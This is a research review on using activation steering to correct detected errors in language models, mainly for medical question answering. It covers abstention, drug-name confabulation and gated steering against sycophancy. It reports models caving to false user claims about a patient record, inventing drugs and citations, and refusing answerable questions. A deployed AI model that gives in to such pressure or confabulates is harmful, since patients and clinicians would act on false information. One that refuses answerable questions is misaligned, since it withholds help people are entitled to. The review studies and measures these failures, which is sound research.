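Liu then steered the model on MedQA's 1,273 test questions. The basic vector was the mean activation on right answers minus the mean on one type of error. Liu added this vector at layer 16 while the model wrote. Other versions used probe weights, several layers at once, activations from the end of the question, or a subspace of up to five directions. None of the 29 settings produced a reliable gain, and several did significant harm. Six of the settings used only 1,175 questions. The table shows some of the 29, along with two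 methods that do not add a fixed vector.

| Intervention | Change in accuracy (points) | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector for the detected type of error | −0.2 | 32% | 17% |
| Vector from the end of the question | +1.6 | 35% | 16% |
| Overthinking probe, strength 1.5 | +1.5 | 36% | 16% |
| Overthinking probe, strength 3 | −3.8 | 34% | 22% |
| Shared correctness vector | −12.1 | 28% | 34% |
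| Erasing the overthinking direction | −3.6 | 31% | 21% |
| Learned non-linear edit | +2.8 | 33% | 12% |

Every intervention, including those that did harm overall, corrected about a third of the wrong answers. The interventions differed mainly in how many right answers they made wrong, so many of the corrections may have little to do with the chosen direction. An overthinking error is defined as a wrong answer to a question that the model gets right at least 60% of the time when it simply answers again, so almost any disturbance might correct it. Liu used much less randomness in the steering tests, but unsteered accuracy still ranged from 64.0% to 67.4% between runs. Liu does not report a question-by-question comparison of two unsteered runs, which would show how many corrections happen without steering.

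Sadeghi and Becker found a similar pattern on PopQA, a set of factual questions. They looked at wrong answers to questions that the model had answered correctly in at least one of five further attempts. Steering towards "unknown" corrected 11%, 3% and 3% of these errors in the three models, while a random vector corrected 6%, 6% and 9%. The figures are rough because each model had only 33 to 71 such errors. They interpret the corrections as the effect of small pushes on answers that were nearly tied.

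Liu's null result does not rule out a gain of two points, because the 95% confidence interval for the vector matched to the detected type of error runs from −2.8 to +2.4 points. Liu argues that so many results near zero make a real gain extremely unlikely, but the calculation treats the settings as independent, even though they use the same questions and many of the vectors are similar. Further tests do support the general pattern. Nine settings on Qwen2.5-7B changed accuracy by between −0.9 and +0.8 points, and steering brought no gain on 300 science and mathematics questions from MMLU.

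The two largest losses in the table came from pushing answers along the shared correctness vector and from erasing the overthinking direction. The shared vector is the average of the vectors for three types of error: overthinking, wrong facts and faulty logic. Pushing every answer along it towards "correct" lowered the score by 12.1 points. Erasure removes an activation's component along a direction *d*, replacing *x* with *x* − (*x·d*)*d*. Erasing the overthinking direction corrected 131 answers but broke 177. If that direction carried only the error, erasing it should have helped or done nothing.

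Erasing ten random directions on 300 of the questions raised accuracy by an average of only 0.3 points, which suggests that the overthinking direction matters for accuracy. But a random direction in 4,096 dimensions usually carries a tiny part of an activation, and the overthinking direction may carry much more, so erasing it may have disturbed the model more. A variant that allowed for the normal spread of activations lowered accuracy by 2.1 points, which was not statistically significant.

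### The specificity ratio and the refusal control

Liu's preferred explanation is entanglement, meaning that the direction marking an error overlaps with the computation that produces right answers. To measure this, Liu introduced the specificity ratio. If *v* is the vector for one type of error and *v̄* is the average vector for all three types, the ratio is the share of *v*'s squared length that does not lie along *v̄*:

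specificity = 1 − cos²(*v*, *v̄*).

The ratio for overthinking was 0.119, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.94, so 88% of the vector lies along the average of the three.

To check that the steering code worked, Liu also used it to make the same model refuse requests. Liu derived the refusal vector from 20 harmless and 20 harmful prompts. On 50 borderline prompts, steering raised the number of refusals from 4 to at most 9. Seven prompts drew more refusals when Liu steered towards refusal than when Liu steered away from it, and none drew fewer (p = 0.008, one-sided). The refusal direction had a specificity ratio of 0.999, and Liu suggests that the ratio may predict which directions can steer a model.

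The ratio is weak evidence for entanglement. It shows that three kinds of medical error look alike in the activations, but not whether right answers depend on the direction. Almost any direction unrelated to medical errors would score close to 1, including a random vector with no useful effect. The damage from the shared vector is more relevant, because it came from changing the model's computation.

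Refusal was also an easy test, because a model usually settles whether to refuse in its first few words, whereas a medical answer depends on a long chain of reasoning. The refusal control shows that the code could change the model's behaviour, but the set-up did not clearly reproduce the best-known success of steering. When Liu used the same code to add truthfulness vectors on 417 TruthfulQA questions, accuracy rose by 0.3 to 3.1 points, and no gain was statistically significant.

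### Learned edits, repeated answers and abstention

Liu also trained a small network to compute a different change for each activation. The training moved activations on overthinking errors towards the mean for right answers and penalised changes to activations that were already right. Accuracy rose from 66.8% to 69.7%, a gain of 2.8 points before rounding (p = 0.025). The network corrected 140 wrong answers but made 104 right answers wrong. This suggests that tailoring the edit to each activation can work where a fixed vector fails. But the gain is smaller than the spread between unsteered runs, and the unsteered baseline in a separate prompting experiment reached 68.9%, so the result needs replication.

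Taking the most common of ten answers worked much better, raising accuracy by 7.4 points to 72.7%, but it took ten times the compute. Overthinking errors are defined as errors on questions where at least six of the ten answers are right, so a majority vote always corrects them. It corrected only 18.6% of other errors. None of Liu's ten prompt variants reliably improved accuracy in a single attempt, and asking the model to criticise and revise its own answer lowered accuracy by 5.9 points.

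Liu fitted a probe to predict whether a finished answer was correct, and it was somewhat useful for deciding which questions a model should leave unanswered. It reached an AUROC of 0.610 on the test questions, compared with 0.569 for the best measure based on output probabilities. Answering only the 60% of questions with the highest probe scores raised accuracy by 5.5 percentage points, to 72.3%. A hospital using this method would have to pass the other 40% of questions to a person, for a fairly small improvement in accuracy on those the model answered.

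Asking the model to state its confidence gave a slightly higher AUROC of 0.635, but the changed prompt lowered accuracy by 5.7 points. Agreement among ten answers gave an AUROC of 0.804. A probe can therefore provide a warning with little computation when a system can generate only one answer per question, but it is a poor substitute for repeated answers when the system can generate more.

### No corrections on TriviaQA

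Results on short factual questions were even worse. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters on 500 TriviaQA questions. They added a difference-of-means vector at six strengths, three in each direction. No wrong answer became right in any of the 42 combinations of model and strength.

Roy and colleagues intervened at only one layer and one position, the last token of the question, whereas inference-time intervention shifts dozens of attention heads at every token of the answer. The effect might have faded before the model reached the important part of the answer. They got the same result with a second layer, but did not try intervening at several positions.

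A correction rate of exactly zero is surprising, because random vectors corrected some answers in the triage study and on PopQA. Roy and colleagues found no corrections even when the models sampled their answers with some randomness, which should have corrected a few by luck. They do not report how many outputs changed or how many right answers became wrong, and they had no equivalent of Liu's refusal control. The steering may have been too weak to change the text, or a fault may have stopped it from reaching the model. Steering also had little to recover in the smallest models, since GPT-2 Small answered only 13% of the questions correctly and had probably never stored most of the missing facts.

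Roy and colleagues also compared the probes with a simpler detector, the probability the model assigned to its own answer. This output confidence detected errors better than the probes in all five models with at least 410 million parameters. The reported size of the gap differs between their text and their table. For Pythia-6.9B it is 0.157 AUROC in the text and 0.101 in the table, and for Qwen2.5-7B it is 0.087 and 0.081. The table's gaps match the scores printed beside them, so they are probably correct. Unlike output confidence, probes can flag a question before the model has written anything.

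### When the probe identifies the right answer

Steering can correct detected errors when the probe indicates which answer is right. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave models a list of six words, each paired with a task, followed by a long block of distracting text. They then asked for the task paired with one of the words. On many of the questions a model got wrong, a probe could still read the right task from the model's activations.

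When the model's answer differed from the probe's, the researchers pushed the activation from the average for the model's answer towards the average for the probe's answer. Accuracy rose in all eight models, by 16.8 points on average. A random push of the same size corrected only 2% to 18% of the errors. Because the probe was sometimes incorrect, steering also made between 3% and 36% of the right answers wrong, depending on the model.

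These conditions were far more favourable than Liu's because the answer was in the prompt, it was a single token from a short list, and the vector changed with each question. A medical exam also has a short list of options, so researchers could try the same approach there. A free-text answer about a patient's treatment has no such list, and a fixed truthfulness direction does not point to any particular answer.

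### What might be stopping the correction

One explanation is that the probe's direction correlates with errors but does not cause them. The weak steering effect of the best probes supports this, as does Billa's finding that steering failed at layers where a probe worked well. This explanation does not easily explain Liu's results, where steering changed 38% to 56% of the answers and some directions did substantial harm. Roy and colleagues' results would fit it, but they would fit equally well with the possibility that the steering never took effect.

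Entanglement better explains that harm and the learned network's small gain, since a network can adapt its edit to avoid disturbing right answers. Liu acknowledges that the direction might instead be a necessary part of correct reasoning. The push may also have been too large, moving right answers into a region that later layers handle badly. Liu lists only one strength for the basic shared vector on Llama. On Qwen, a shared vector did no harm at either of two strengths, so the damage may depend on the model or on the relative size of the push. Testing several strengths, along with random vectors of equal length, would help separate these possibilities.

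Later layers may also undo the push. *Subliminal Clocks* (2026) observed this in diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over many steps. After a push at layer 6, probe readings in the final layers were almost the same as without steering, except when the push was extreme. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) added a vector at one layer and subtracted it again at a later one. In all 14 cases, the effect disappeared unless the subtraction came late in the network, at around layers 18 to 25, so the push had to survive through most of the model to change the output.

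Models can also recover in the text itself. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, pushed models towards irrelevant topics. Llama-3.3-70B interrupted itself and gave a better answer in 3.8% of its answers, while smaller models did so less than 1% of the time. These figures exclude recoveries that the model did not announce. Even so, neither kind of recovery can fully explain Liu's results, because a push that the model had fully undone would not have changed so many answers. Recovery could still explain the results on TriviaQA and why the autoencoder edit in the triage study changed no answers. Measuring activations at later layers after the push would test this, but neither study reports such measurements.

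Finally, an error may build up during the reasoning, so that no single correction at the start can prevent it. Liu found that a probe detected overthinking with a balanced accuracy of 54.4% at the end of the question and 62.3% at the end of the answer, an increase of about 8 points. Balanced accuracy gives both classes equal weight. Liu also reports 71.6% accuracy at the end of the answer, but that figure is not balanced, so comparing it with the 54.4% would overstate the increase as 17 points.

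The success of majority voting also fits this explanation, because each new attempt can avoid an earlier attempt's wrong turn. Liu's test of timing is harder to interpret. Steering only the first half of the answer lowered the score by 11 points, and steering only the second half lowered it by 7, but an early disturbance would do more harm under almost any explanation, since everything written later depends on it. Liu also tried steering only when a probe signalled an error, and found no reliable gain on 300 questions. The probe had been trained on finished answers and flagged 93% of the tokens in answers still being written, so it could not locate the wrong turn. Liu did not test steering at the step where the reasoning first fails.

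### Checks before trying to steer

Liu proposes four checks: a high specificity ratio, a small spread within each group relative to the distance between the group means, similar geometry in different models, and good alignment between subject areas at the steering layer. The overthinking direction failed all four, while the refusal direction passed the checks on specificity, spread and similarity between models. This compares only two directions, which differ in many other ways, and Liu presents the checks as hypotheses, not validated predictors.

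Billa offers a more broadly tested check based on the logit lens, which uses the model's final conversion step to turn activations from earlier layers into word scores. If the right word already scores highest at some layer, steering there is likely to work. Across 24 concepts, the best logit-lens accuracy at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the effect of steering in five models. Part of this correlation comes from concepts on which both the lens and steering failed. Without them, it fell to about 0.5 in two of the smaller models.

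The check covers only single-token answers, and steering counted as successful if it moved the model towards a chosen word, whether or not that word was true. In one demonstration, steering made Gemma-2-2B place Big Ben in Paris. Steering can also work when the logit-lens score is poor. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports 88% accuracy when steering a Llama model to name capital cities, although the right answer was among the lens's top ten words only 5.6% of the time.

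Steering towards the known right answer is a more informative check. If that fails, a probe cannot supply a better target, so the problem lies in the layer or the kind of steering. In Ravulapalli and colleagues' main test, steering towards the right answer corrected every error in some models but only 18% in DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) used the same comparison on an early training checkpoint of Pythia-1.4B. The right target corrected 239 of 298 errors, the probe's target 56 and a random direction 12. The layer responded well to steering at that stage, which suggests that the probe often chose the wrong target. So far, researchers have tried this check only on artificial word-pairing tasks.

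The sign of the vector also needs testing. On three of the four tasks in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026), the difference-of-means vector pushed the model away from the intended behaviour in most layers.

A hospital could run these checks on a few hundred of its own questions and add a small trial of the fitted vector, its reverse, a random vector of the same length and a second unsteered run. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) argues for judging findings about a model's internals by such tests and for comparing the results with prompting and fine-tuning. A trial of this size could reveal serious harm but could not confirm a small benefit. Liu estimates that even with 1,273 questions, each steering test had only about a 20% chance of detecting a small real effect.

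## Rare cases, unfamiliar terms and missing knowledge

Liu's overthinking errors were a favourable test for steering, because the model usually answered those questions correctly. Rare diseases, obscure statutes and new compounds are harder, since they may appear only a few times in a model's training data, or never. The model may lack the fact, which no steering vector can supply, or it may have stored the fact but seldom retrieve it. The tokeniser, which splits text into tokens, may also cut an unfamiliar term into pieces that carry little information for the model. How much steering can help with rare cases depends on how common each of these problems is.

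### How accuracy falls with rarity

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) measured how accuracy on trivia questions varies with the number of relevant training documents. For a question such as where the poet Dante was born, it counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, a large open-weight model of the time, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. These counts overstate how many documents give the answer. In a sample of 300, only a third contained enough information to answer the question, so 10 relevant documents may give the answer only three times.

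Human annotators, who had the background text, did best on the questions with the fewest relevant training documents, so questions about rare facts do not seem to be inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell most on questions that originally had many documents, which is good evidence that exposure to those documents produces the knowledge. They estimated from the trend across model sizes that a model might need a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare facts.

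That estimate now looks too pessimistic. Calderon and colleagues tested whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the original Wikipedia text up to the answer and asking it to complete the statement. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. Popular and rare facts differed more in retrieval. Without reasoning step by step first, the model recalled 84.6% of the popular facts it had stored, but only 63.3% of the rare ones. It therefore lacked about 5% of the rare facts and failed to retrieve another 35%. Reasoning first raised recall of the stored rare facts by 20 points, compared with 11 for the popular ones.

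Steering might correct such retrieval failures, but Gemini 3 Pro's weights are closed, and the open-weight models that a hospital could steer store far fewer facts. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts missing was 85% for the 1-billion-parameter model and 23% for the 27-billion-parameter model.

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) had LLaMA-3-8B, a typical candidate for steering, complete 12,293 factual sentences. They sorted the results into three groups by how often people view the subject's Wikipedia page. The model was right 52% of the time in the most viewed group and 5% of the time in the least viewed.

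They also separated two kinds of wrong answer by blocking the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the sentence. If this changed the output a lot, they concluded that the error came from something the model associated with the subject, as in "Barack Obama was born in the city of Chicago". If the output changed little, the name had little effect on the answer, as when the model guesses that an unknown Brenda Johnston was born in Portland. Such guesses made up 94% of all answers in the least popular group. The model had to complete a sentence and had no natural way to decline, so a chat model might confabulate less. Even so, an 8-billion-parameter model seems to contain very little information about rare subjects that steering could bring out.

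All these subjects have an entry in Wikipedia or Wikidata. A disease with only a few dozen case reports, or a ruling that no commentator has discussed, could be rarer than anything in these tests.

### Drug names in pieces

Tokenisers probably split a name like "ainovirine" into several fragments. The survey *The Rise of Small Language Models in Healthcare* (2025) reports that standard tokenisers handle drug names and diagnostic codes poorly, and that splitting a code can hide the structure of the coding system. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) proposes measuring a "tokenization penalty", the loss in performance caused by how text is split. This penalty is hard to separate from the effect of rarity, because tokenisers keep frequent words whole and split rare ones. Steering cannot undo the split, which happens before the first layer. At most, it could change how later layers combine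 the fragments.

With drug names, the bigger risk may be that a model infers too much from one part of the name. Official naming rules give related drugs the same ending, such as "-cillin" for a group of antibiotics. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) attached real endings to invented stems, producing names such as "dimicillin", and asked ten models about them. The models often picked the definition that fitted the ending, although "non-existent drug" was one of the options. In open questions, two models adapted to medicine, Meditron3-7B and HuatuoGPT, were the most likely to treat invented drugs as real. Of 70 answers the researchers examined that had accepted an invented drug, 79% contained claims that belonged to real drugs.

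They then tested how much models rely on endings for 653 real drugs. For each name, they replaced the stem, the ending or both with invented syllables and measured how much probability the model still gave to the correct definition. The results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with four options to choose from, were as follows:

| What the model's recognition mainly depended on | Number of drugs | Correct definition ranked first (%) |
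|---|---|---|
| The whole name | 157 | 93.2 |
| The ending | 206 | 92.8 |
| The stem, or a mixture | 40 | about 90 |
| Nothing reliable | 250 | 21.0 |

For the 250 drugs in the last row, the real name helped the model no more reliably than a made-up one, and the model's accuracy was slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. These drugs look like cases of missing knowledge. The 206 drugs for which the model relies on the name's ending are more misleading, because it gets the class right but may know nothing else about the drug. In one case, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct described antazoline using the mechanism of naphazoline.

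OLMo's training data are public, so Mo and colleagues could also count how often each drug appears in them. On the multiple-choice questions, the model relied more on the ending of a drug's name when the drug appeared less often, though the correlation was weak (−0.21). This reliance was not significantly associated with how the tokeniser split the name, which suggests that rarity affects it more than awkward splits do, at least for drugs.

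ChatGPT's wrong advice about ainovirine could be an error of this kind, since other HIV drugs with different food rules share the ending "-virine", but nobody has tested that explanation. If it is right, the model has stored a rule for a different drug, and steering towards "true" could easily strengthen that rule. Mo and colleagues found directions in the early and middle layers that increase or decrease a model's reliance on the ending of a drug's name. Reducing that reliance would presumably make "dimicillin" less convincing, but it could also stop the model from identifying the correct class of many real drugs.

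### How models tell known names from unknown ones

A model that lacks a fact can still be useful if it recognises the gap. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for signs of this recognition in the sparse autoencoder features of Gemma 2. They asked the model about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong. Some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones, across all four types. One "unknown" feature responded to "Michael Joordan" but not to the correct spelling.

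The researchers then steered the 2-billion-parameter chat model with these features on 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model decline nearly every question. Removing its direction from the weights made refusals much rarer, and strengthening the "known" feature reduced them slightly. In one example, without steering, the model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, but it invented an answer when steered with the "known" feature. The researchers also tested ten random features for comparison. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

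Every question in that test deserved a refusal, so the near-perfect refusal rate doesn't show whether the steered model would still answer questions it should. The same steering also made the model decline to answer about a famous basketball player. The added vector was about twice as long as the activation, which would be a large disturbance to any model. Ferrando and colleagues found part of the reason for the effect. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made later attention heads attend less to the name, including some that normally retrieve facts about it. This kind of steering may therefore block the model's access to knowledge it has, as well as make it more cautious.

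Anthropic researchers proposed a fuller mechanism in a 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, published in the company's Transformer Circuits Thread. In their account, features that lead to "I can't answer" are active by default whenever a user asks the chat model something. A familiar name activates "known entity" features, which suppress the default refusal, so the model answers "Basketball" when asked about Michael Jordan. When asked about Michael Batkin, whose name does not activate those features, it apologises and replies that it has no record of him.

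Interventions mostly supported this account. When the researchers strengthened the "known" features for the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. When they weakened those features for the question about Jordan, the model sometimes gave uncertain replies such as "Underspecified". But strengthening the "unknown name" features did not make the model refuse to answer about Jordan, and the interventions generally had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

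Even if the account is right, recognising a name is different from knowing the answer. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one that he did not write. Several "known" features were active, and when they were substantially weakened, Claude declined to answer. The invented citation "Himmelstein v. Comcast" may have arisen in a similar way, since Comcast is a familiar company, and a drug name with a familiar ending might also suppress the default refusal. The evidence covers neither legal cases nor drugs, so both suggestions go beyond it.

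Cheang and colleagues found that the same distinction limits detection. On LLaMA, detectors separated ungrounded guesses from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93, but the range was only 0.48 to 0.69 for errors based on associations with the subject. A detector could therefore be good at flagging guesses about a disease that rarely appears in the model's training data, yet miss a wrong dose for a common drug. Asking the model to check its own answers may have the opposite weakness. *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (2025) reports that models detected more of their own errors on subjects where they had more knowledge. A model presumably needs some relevant knowledge to check a claim, whereas a probe can use the model's failure to recognise the subject as its signal.

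### Steering towards abstention

When a model lacks a fact, steering it towards truth may make it decline to answer or replace one invention with another. LLaMA-7B declined more often at higher steering strengths. The fitting data could affect which happens. If the true answers used for fitting mostly concern familiar subjects and the false ones unfamiliar subjects, the difference of means will point partly towards familiarity. Steering Gemma towards familiarity made it invent an answer about Wilson Brown. For rare cases, it makes more sense to fit a direction for abstention and test it both on questions the model can answer and on questions it can't.

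Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, computed a steering vector from pairs of questions that differ only in whether the subject exists. For example, one pair asks who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and who wrote *Starlight Reverie*, an invented novel. The vector was the mean difference in Qwen3-4B's activations over 64 pairs, and they tested it on 128 others. Adding it in some of the middle layers made the model decline more questions about invented subjects, but also more questions with real answers. Random vectors had no clear effect, and vectors from unmatched sets of questions controlled abstention less well.

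The test scored only whether the model declined to answer, so it does not show whether the remaining answers got better or worse. An invented novel is also an easier case than a rare disease, because a model may know some facts about the disease but not others.

Other studies have found similar false refusals. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), adding refusal directions to models while they answered ordinary prompts generally increased refusals, most strongly in Llama and less in Gemma. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compares 11 refusal directions, most of them fitted on unsafe requests. Itai and colleagues note that steering along any of them involved a similar trade-off between wanted and unwanted refusals.

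*Dr. No* (2026), a study of models that read images, found that prompting them to refuse unanswerable questions improved the overall score but also caused more needless refusals.

One apparent exception is *Steering to Say No* (2026), in which calibrated steering made image-reading models decline questions outside a chosen subject, with few false refusals inside it. That is easier than recognising missing knowledge, because a question itself shows its subject, but the wording of "Should patients take ainovirine with food?" doesn't show whether the model has stored the answer.

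Directions for different kinds of refusal also overlap. Itai and colleagues subtracted the direction for refusing harmful requests while Qwen3-4B answered a question about a made-up film character. The model had expressed doubt without steering, but now it named an actress who does not exist. A hospital that steers an overcautious model to refuse less could therefore also make it confabulate more. The overlap is only partial, though. *There Is More to Refusal* reports that, with the safety direction removed, the model still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond its abilities.

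Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned models to refuse questions they had answered wrongly, while keeping their correct answers. The models learned to refuse 82% of the questions that had produced ungrounded guesses, but only 33% of those that had produced errors based on associations. Steering would probably face the same limit, because it has to work with the same activations.

Abstention is also easy to measure badly. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), nearly all of Qwen3-1.7B's refusals began with a phrase about its 2023 knowledge cut-off, and a probe for refusal partly detected that the phrase was coming. A steering vector based on such a probe might promote the phrase more than the judgement behind it. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) found that adding an "Unknown" option to multiple-choice questions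 could by itself produce many abstentions, and attributed this to having an extra option, whatever its meaning. The steered and unsteered models should therefore be tested with exactly the same options.

### A gain that misses the rare cases

In this invented example, a hospital tests a model on 900 questions about common conditions and 100 about rare ones. Without steering, the model gets 20% of the common questions and 70% of the rare ones wrong. One steering method corrects 20% of the errors on common questions and none on rare ones, and introduces no new errors. A second method steers the model towards abstention, so that it declines to answer 80% of the rare questions it would have got wrong, 30% of the common ones it would have got wrong, and 10% of all the questions it would have got right.

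| | Wrong, common | Wrong, rare | Right | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 180 | 70 | 750 | 0 |
| Steered towards correction | 144 | 70 | 786 | 0 |
| Steered towards abstention | 126 | 14 | 675 | 185 |

The correction method raises overall accuracy from 75.0% to 78.6%, removing 14% of all errors, but it does not help patients with rare conditions. It could even harm them with little effect on the average. If it also made 3 of the 30 correct answers on rare conditions wrong, overall accuracy would still be 78.3%.

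Accuracy also makes the abstention method look like the worst of the three, at 67.5%, although it leaves the fewest wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a declined question earns nothing, and a wrong answer carries a fixed penalty. Over all 1,000 questions, abstention scores higher than correction if the penalty is more than 1.5 points. For the rare conditions, abstention gives 3 fewer right answers and 56 fewer wrong ones, so it scores higher with almost any penalty. For the common conditions, it gives 108 fewer right answers and only 18 fewer wrong ones, so the penalty would have to be more than 6 points.

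## Refitting on specialist examples and steering only when needed

When a general truthfulness direction fails on a hospital's questions, the hospital can fit a new one on medical examples. It can also add a gate, a detector that switches steering on only when it predicts an error, so that most correct answers stay unchanged. The best results for this combination come from *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (Tripathi, Neupane and colleagues, 2026), which steers two open-weight models to keep to a patient's record when the user contradicts it. In its opening example, the record gives a laboratory value of 4.2 mmol/L and the user insists it is 6.2. The unsteered model agrees and recommends calcium gluconate, whereas the steered model keeps to 4.2 and says the drug is not indicated.

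### Writing the paired examples

Fitting starts with pairs of texts that share a record and a question but end differently. In one pair, the record lists Jane Doe as allergic to the painkiller Percocet, and the question is whether the record supports an allergy to naproxen. In the "grounded" ending, the answer is no because the record doesn't mention naproxen. In the "caving" ending, the answer begins "You are right" and confirms the allergy. Tripathi and colleagues prepared 200 pairs for each of three situations: false claims about the record, pressure to change an answer, and both together. They used 140 pairs from each set for fitting, 20 for tuning the steering strength and 40 for testing.

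In this example, one ending also disagrees with the user while the other agrees. If most pairs are like this, the vector could partly represent disagreement. Yuan and Vlachos warn that vectors from labelled examples are prone to capture a preferred output when that output correlates with success. Adding pairs in which the user is right about the record, so that the grounded ending agrees, would help counter this. The endings should also match in length and hedging, because such cues helped to separate true from false answers in the MedHallu benchmark.

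Small sets bring a risk of overfitting. The 140 pairs give 280 activations, and when activations have more dimensions than there are examples, a linear probe can normally separate the examples perfectly even if the labels are random. High accuracy on the fitting pairs is therefore no evidence of a real direction. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) argues that contrast sets of the usual size need an explicit control for overfitting, and that earlier work on steering against sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) had not reported one. At the least, a hospital should test its probes on pairs from patients outside the fitting set.

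### Heads, strength and gate

As in inference-time intervention, the method ranks attention heads by the accuracy of their probes. Tripathi and colleagues took the top 48 heads for false claims and the top 24 for pressure, then switched each one off and kept only those whose removal reduced the unwanted behaviour. They added this step because a head with an accurate probe is often a poor place to steer. Their worked example for MedGemma lists four remaining heads for false claims. For each head kept, the direction *v* is the difference between the mean activations for grounded and caving endings.

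They then tried a range of strengths on the 20 tuning pairs and kept the smallest that changed the behaviour without making the answers worse. Automatic checks measured whether the answer had changed, whether it now rejected the false claim, and whether it still read fluently. They also compared the model's answers to 20 ordinary medical questions with reference answers.

The gate consists of two detectors, one for false claims and one for pressure. Both read the user's latest message and produce a number *s* between 0 and 1. A steered head then outputs

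h′ = h + α · s · ρ(t) · σ · v,

where *h* is its normal output, α the strength, σ the head's usual spread, and ρ(t) a factor that fades the push after the first few tokens. Suppose α is 6, σ is 0.5 and ρ is 1 at the first token. A challenge that scores 0.78 produces a push of length 2.34, while an ordinary question that scores 0.02 produces one of 0.06. Because the push fades, it mainly affects how the reply opens, for instance with "The record does not support that", and the model continues from there.

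### Results under pressure

Tripathi and colleagues tested Gemma-3-12B, a general model, and MedGemma-1.5-4B, a smaller medical one, on 200 discharge summaries held out from fitting and tuning. The summaries come from MIMIC-IV, a collection of de-identified hospital notes, and the researchers had filled in the missing personal details. In each conversation, the model first answered a neutral question, such as which hospital service the record lists. The user then contradicted the answer four times: with a bare denial, a claim to have checked the record, a claim to have checked it repeatedly, and an appeal to a doctor named in it. Each model had 600 conversations, 200 for each of the three situations. Another language model, GPT-OSS-20B, judged the replies.

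Unsteered MedGemma gave in during 570 of its 600 conversations, and steering made it hold out longer in 551 of them.

| | MedGemma-1.5-4B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Steered model held out longer | 551 | 487 |
| Steered model gave in earlier | 12 | 48 |
| No difference | 37 | 65 |
| AUROC of false-claim gate | 0.744 | 0.807 |
| AUROC of pressure gate | 0.942 | 0.841 |
| Running time compared with unsteered | 1.85× | 1.03× |

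A model that gave in at the third challenge instead of the first would also count as holding out longer. But steered MedGemma probably held out to the end in most of the 551 conversations, because in a separate test on ten records with five challenges each, it gave in at only one point, to the appeal to a doctor's authority.

The damage is harder to judge because steering can make a model give in earlier only if the unsteered model survives the first challenge. On the ten records, unsteered MedGemma survived it in 21 of 30 conversations and unsteered Gemma in 10 of 30. If those proportions also apply to the main test, steering did harm in about 3% of the MedGemma conversations where it could have, and in about 24% of the Gemma ones. These are rough estimates from very few records, but they make Gemma's 48 failures out of 600 look much more serious than the overall rate of 8% does.

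Tripathi and colleagues attribute Gemma's problem partly to interference between the two controls. Switching on one control alone often affected the other behaviour too. On their scale from 0 to 100, where 100 means no interference, Gemma scored 50 and MedGemma 79. The researchers also compared each conversation's activations with those for related behaviours such as speculation and overclaiming. The resulting scores distinguished harmed from improved conversations with an AUROC of about 0.72 in Gemma and 0.71 in MedGemma, although MedGemma's 12 harmful cases are too few for a reliable estimate.

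On ordinary questions, the false-claim gate opened about 4% of the time and the pressure gate about 2%. Steered and unsteered answers were almost identical, with a textual similarity of 0.997 out of 1. A single wrong digit in a dose would barely lower this score, and the study gives no count of how many ordinary answers became right or wrong. But because the gates opened so rarely, steering can hardly have changed more than about 6% of ordinary answers.

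### Legitimate corrections

A doctor who challenges the model may be right. To test how the gates respond to justified challenges, Tripathi and colleagues planted a wrong answer in 100 conversations and had the user ask the model to check the record again. The gates still opened, both averaging about 0.5 in Gemma. In MedGemma, the pressure gate averaged 0.50 and the false-claim gate 0.99, close to its maximum. The gates therefore respond to challenges whether or not they are justified. This is expected because the detectors read only the user's latest message, and "Your previous answer is incorrect" looks the same whether the model's answer was right or wrong.

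Even so, the steered Gemma never denied what was in the record, and the steered MedGemma did so twice. This is some evidence that the vectors represent more than disagreement, since following the record here meant agreeing with the user. But the study counts only explicit denials and does not report how many of the 100 answers the models corrected.

The user in this test never supplied new information. In practice, a nurse may know about an allergy that nobody has yet entered in the record. The gate would wrongly open in that case, and a vector that pulls the model towards the record could make it reject the nurse's true and important statement.

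### Who judged the answers, and what the task was

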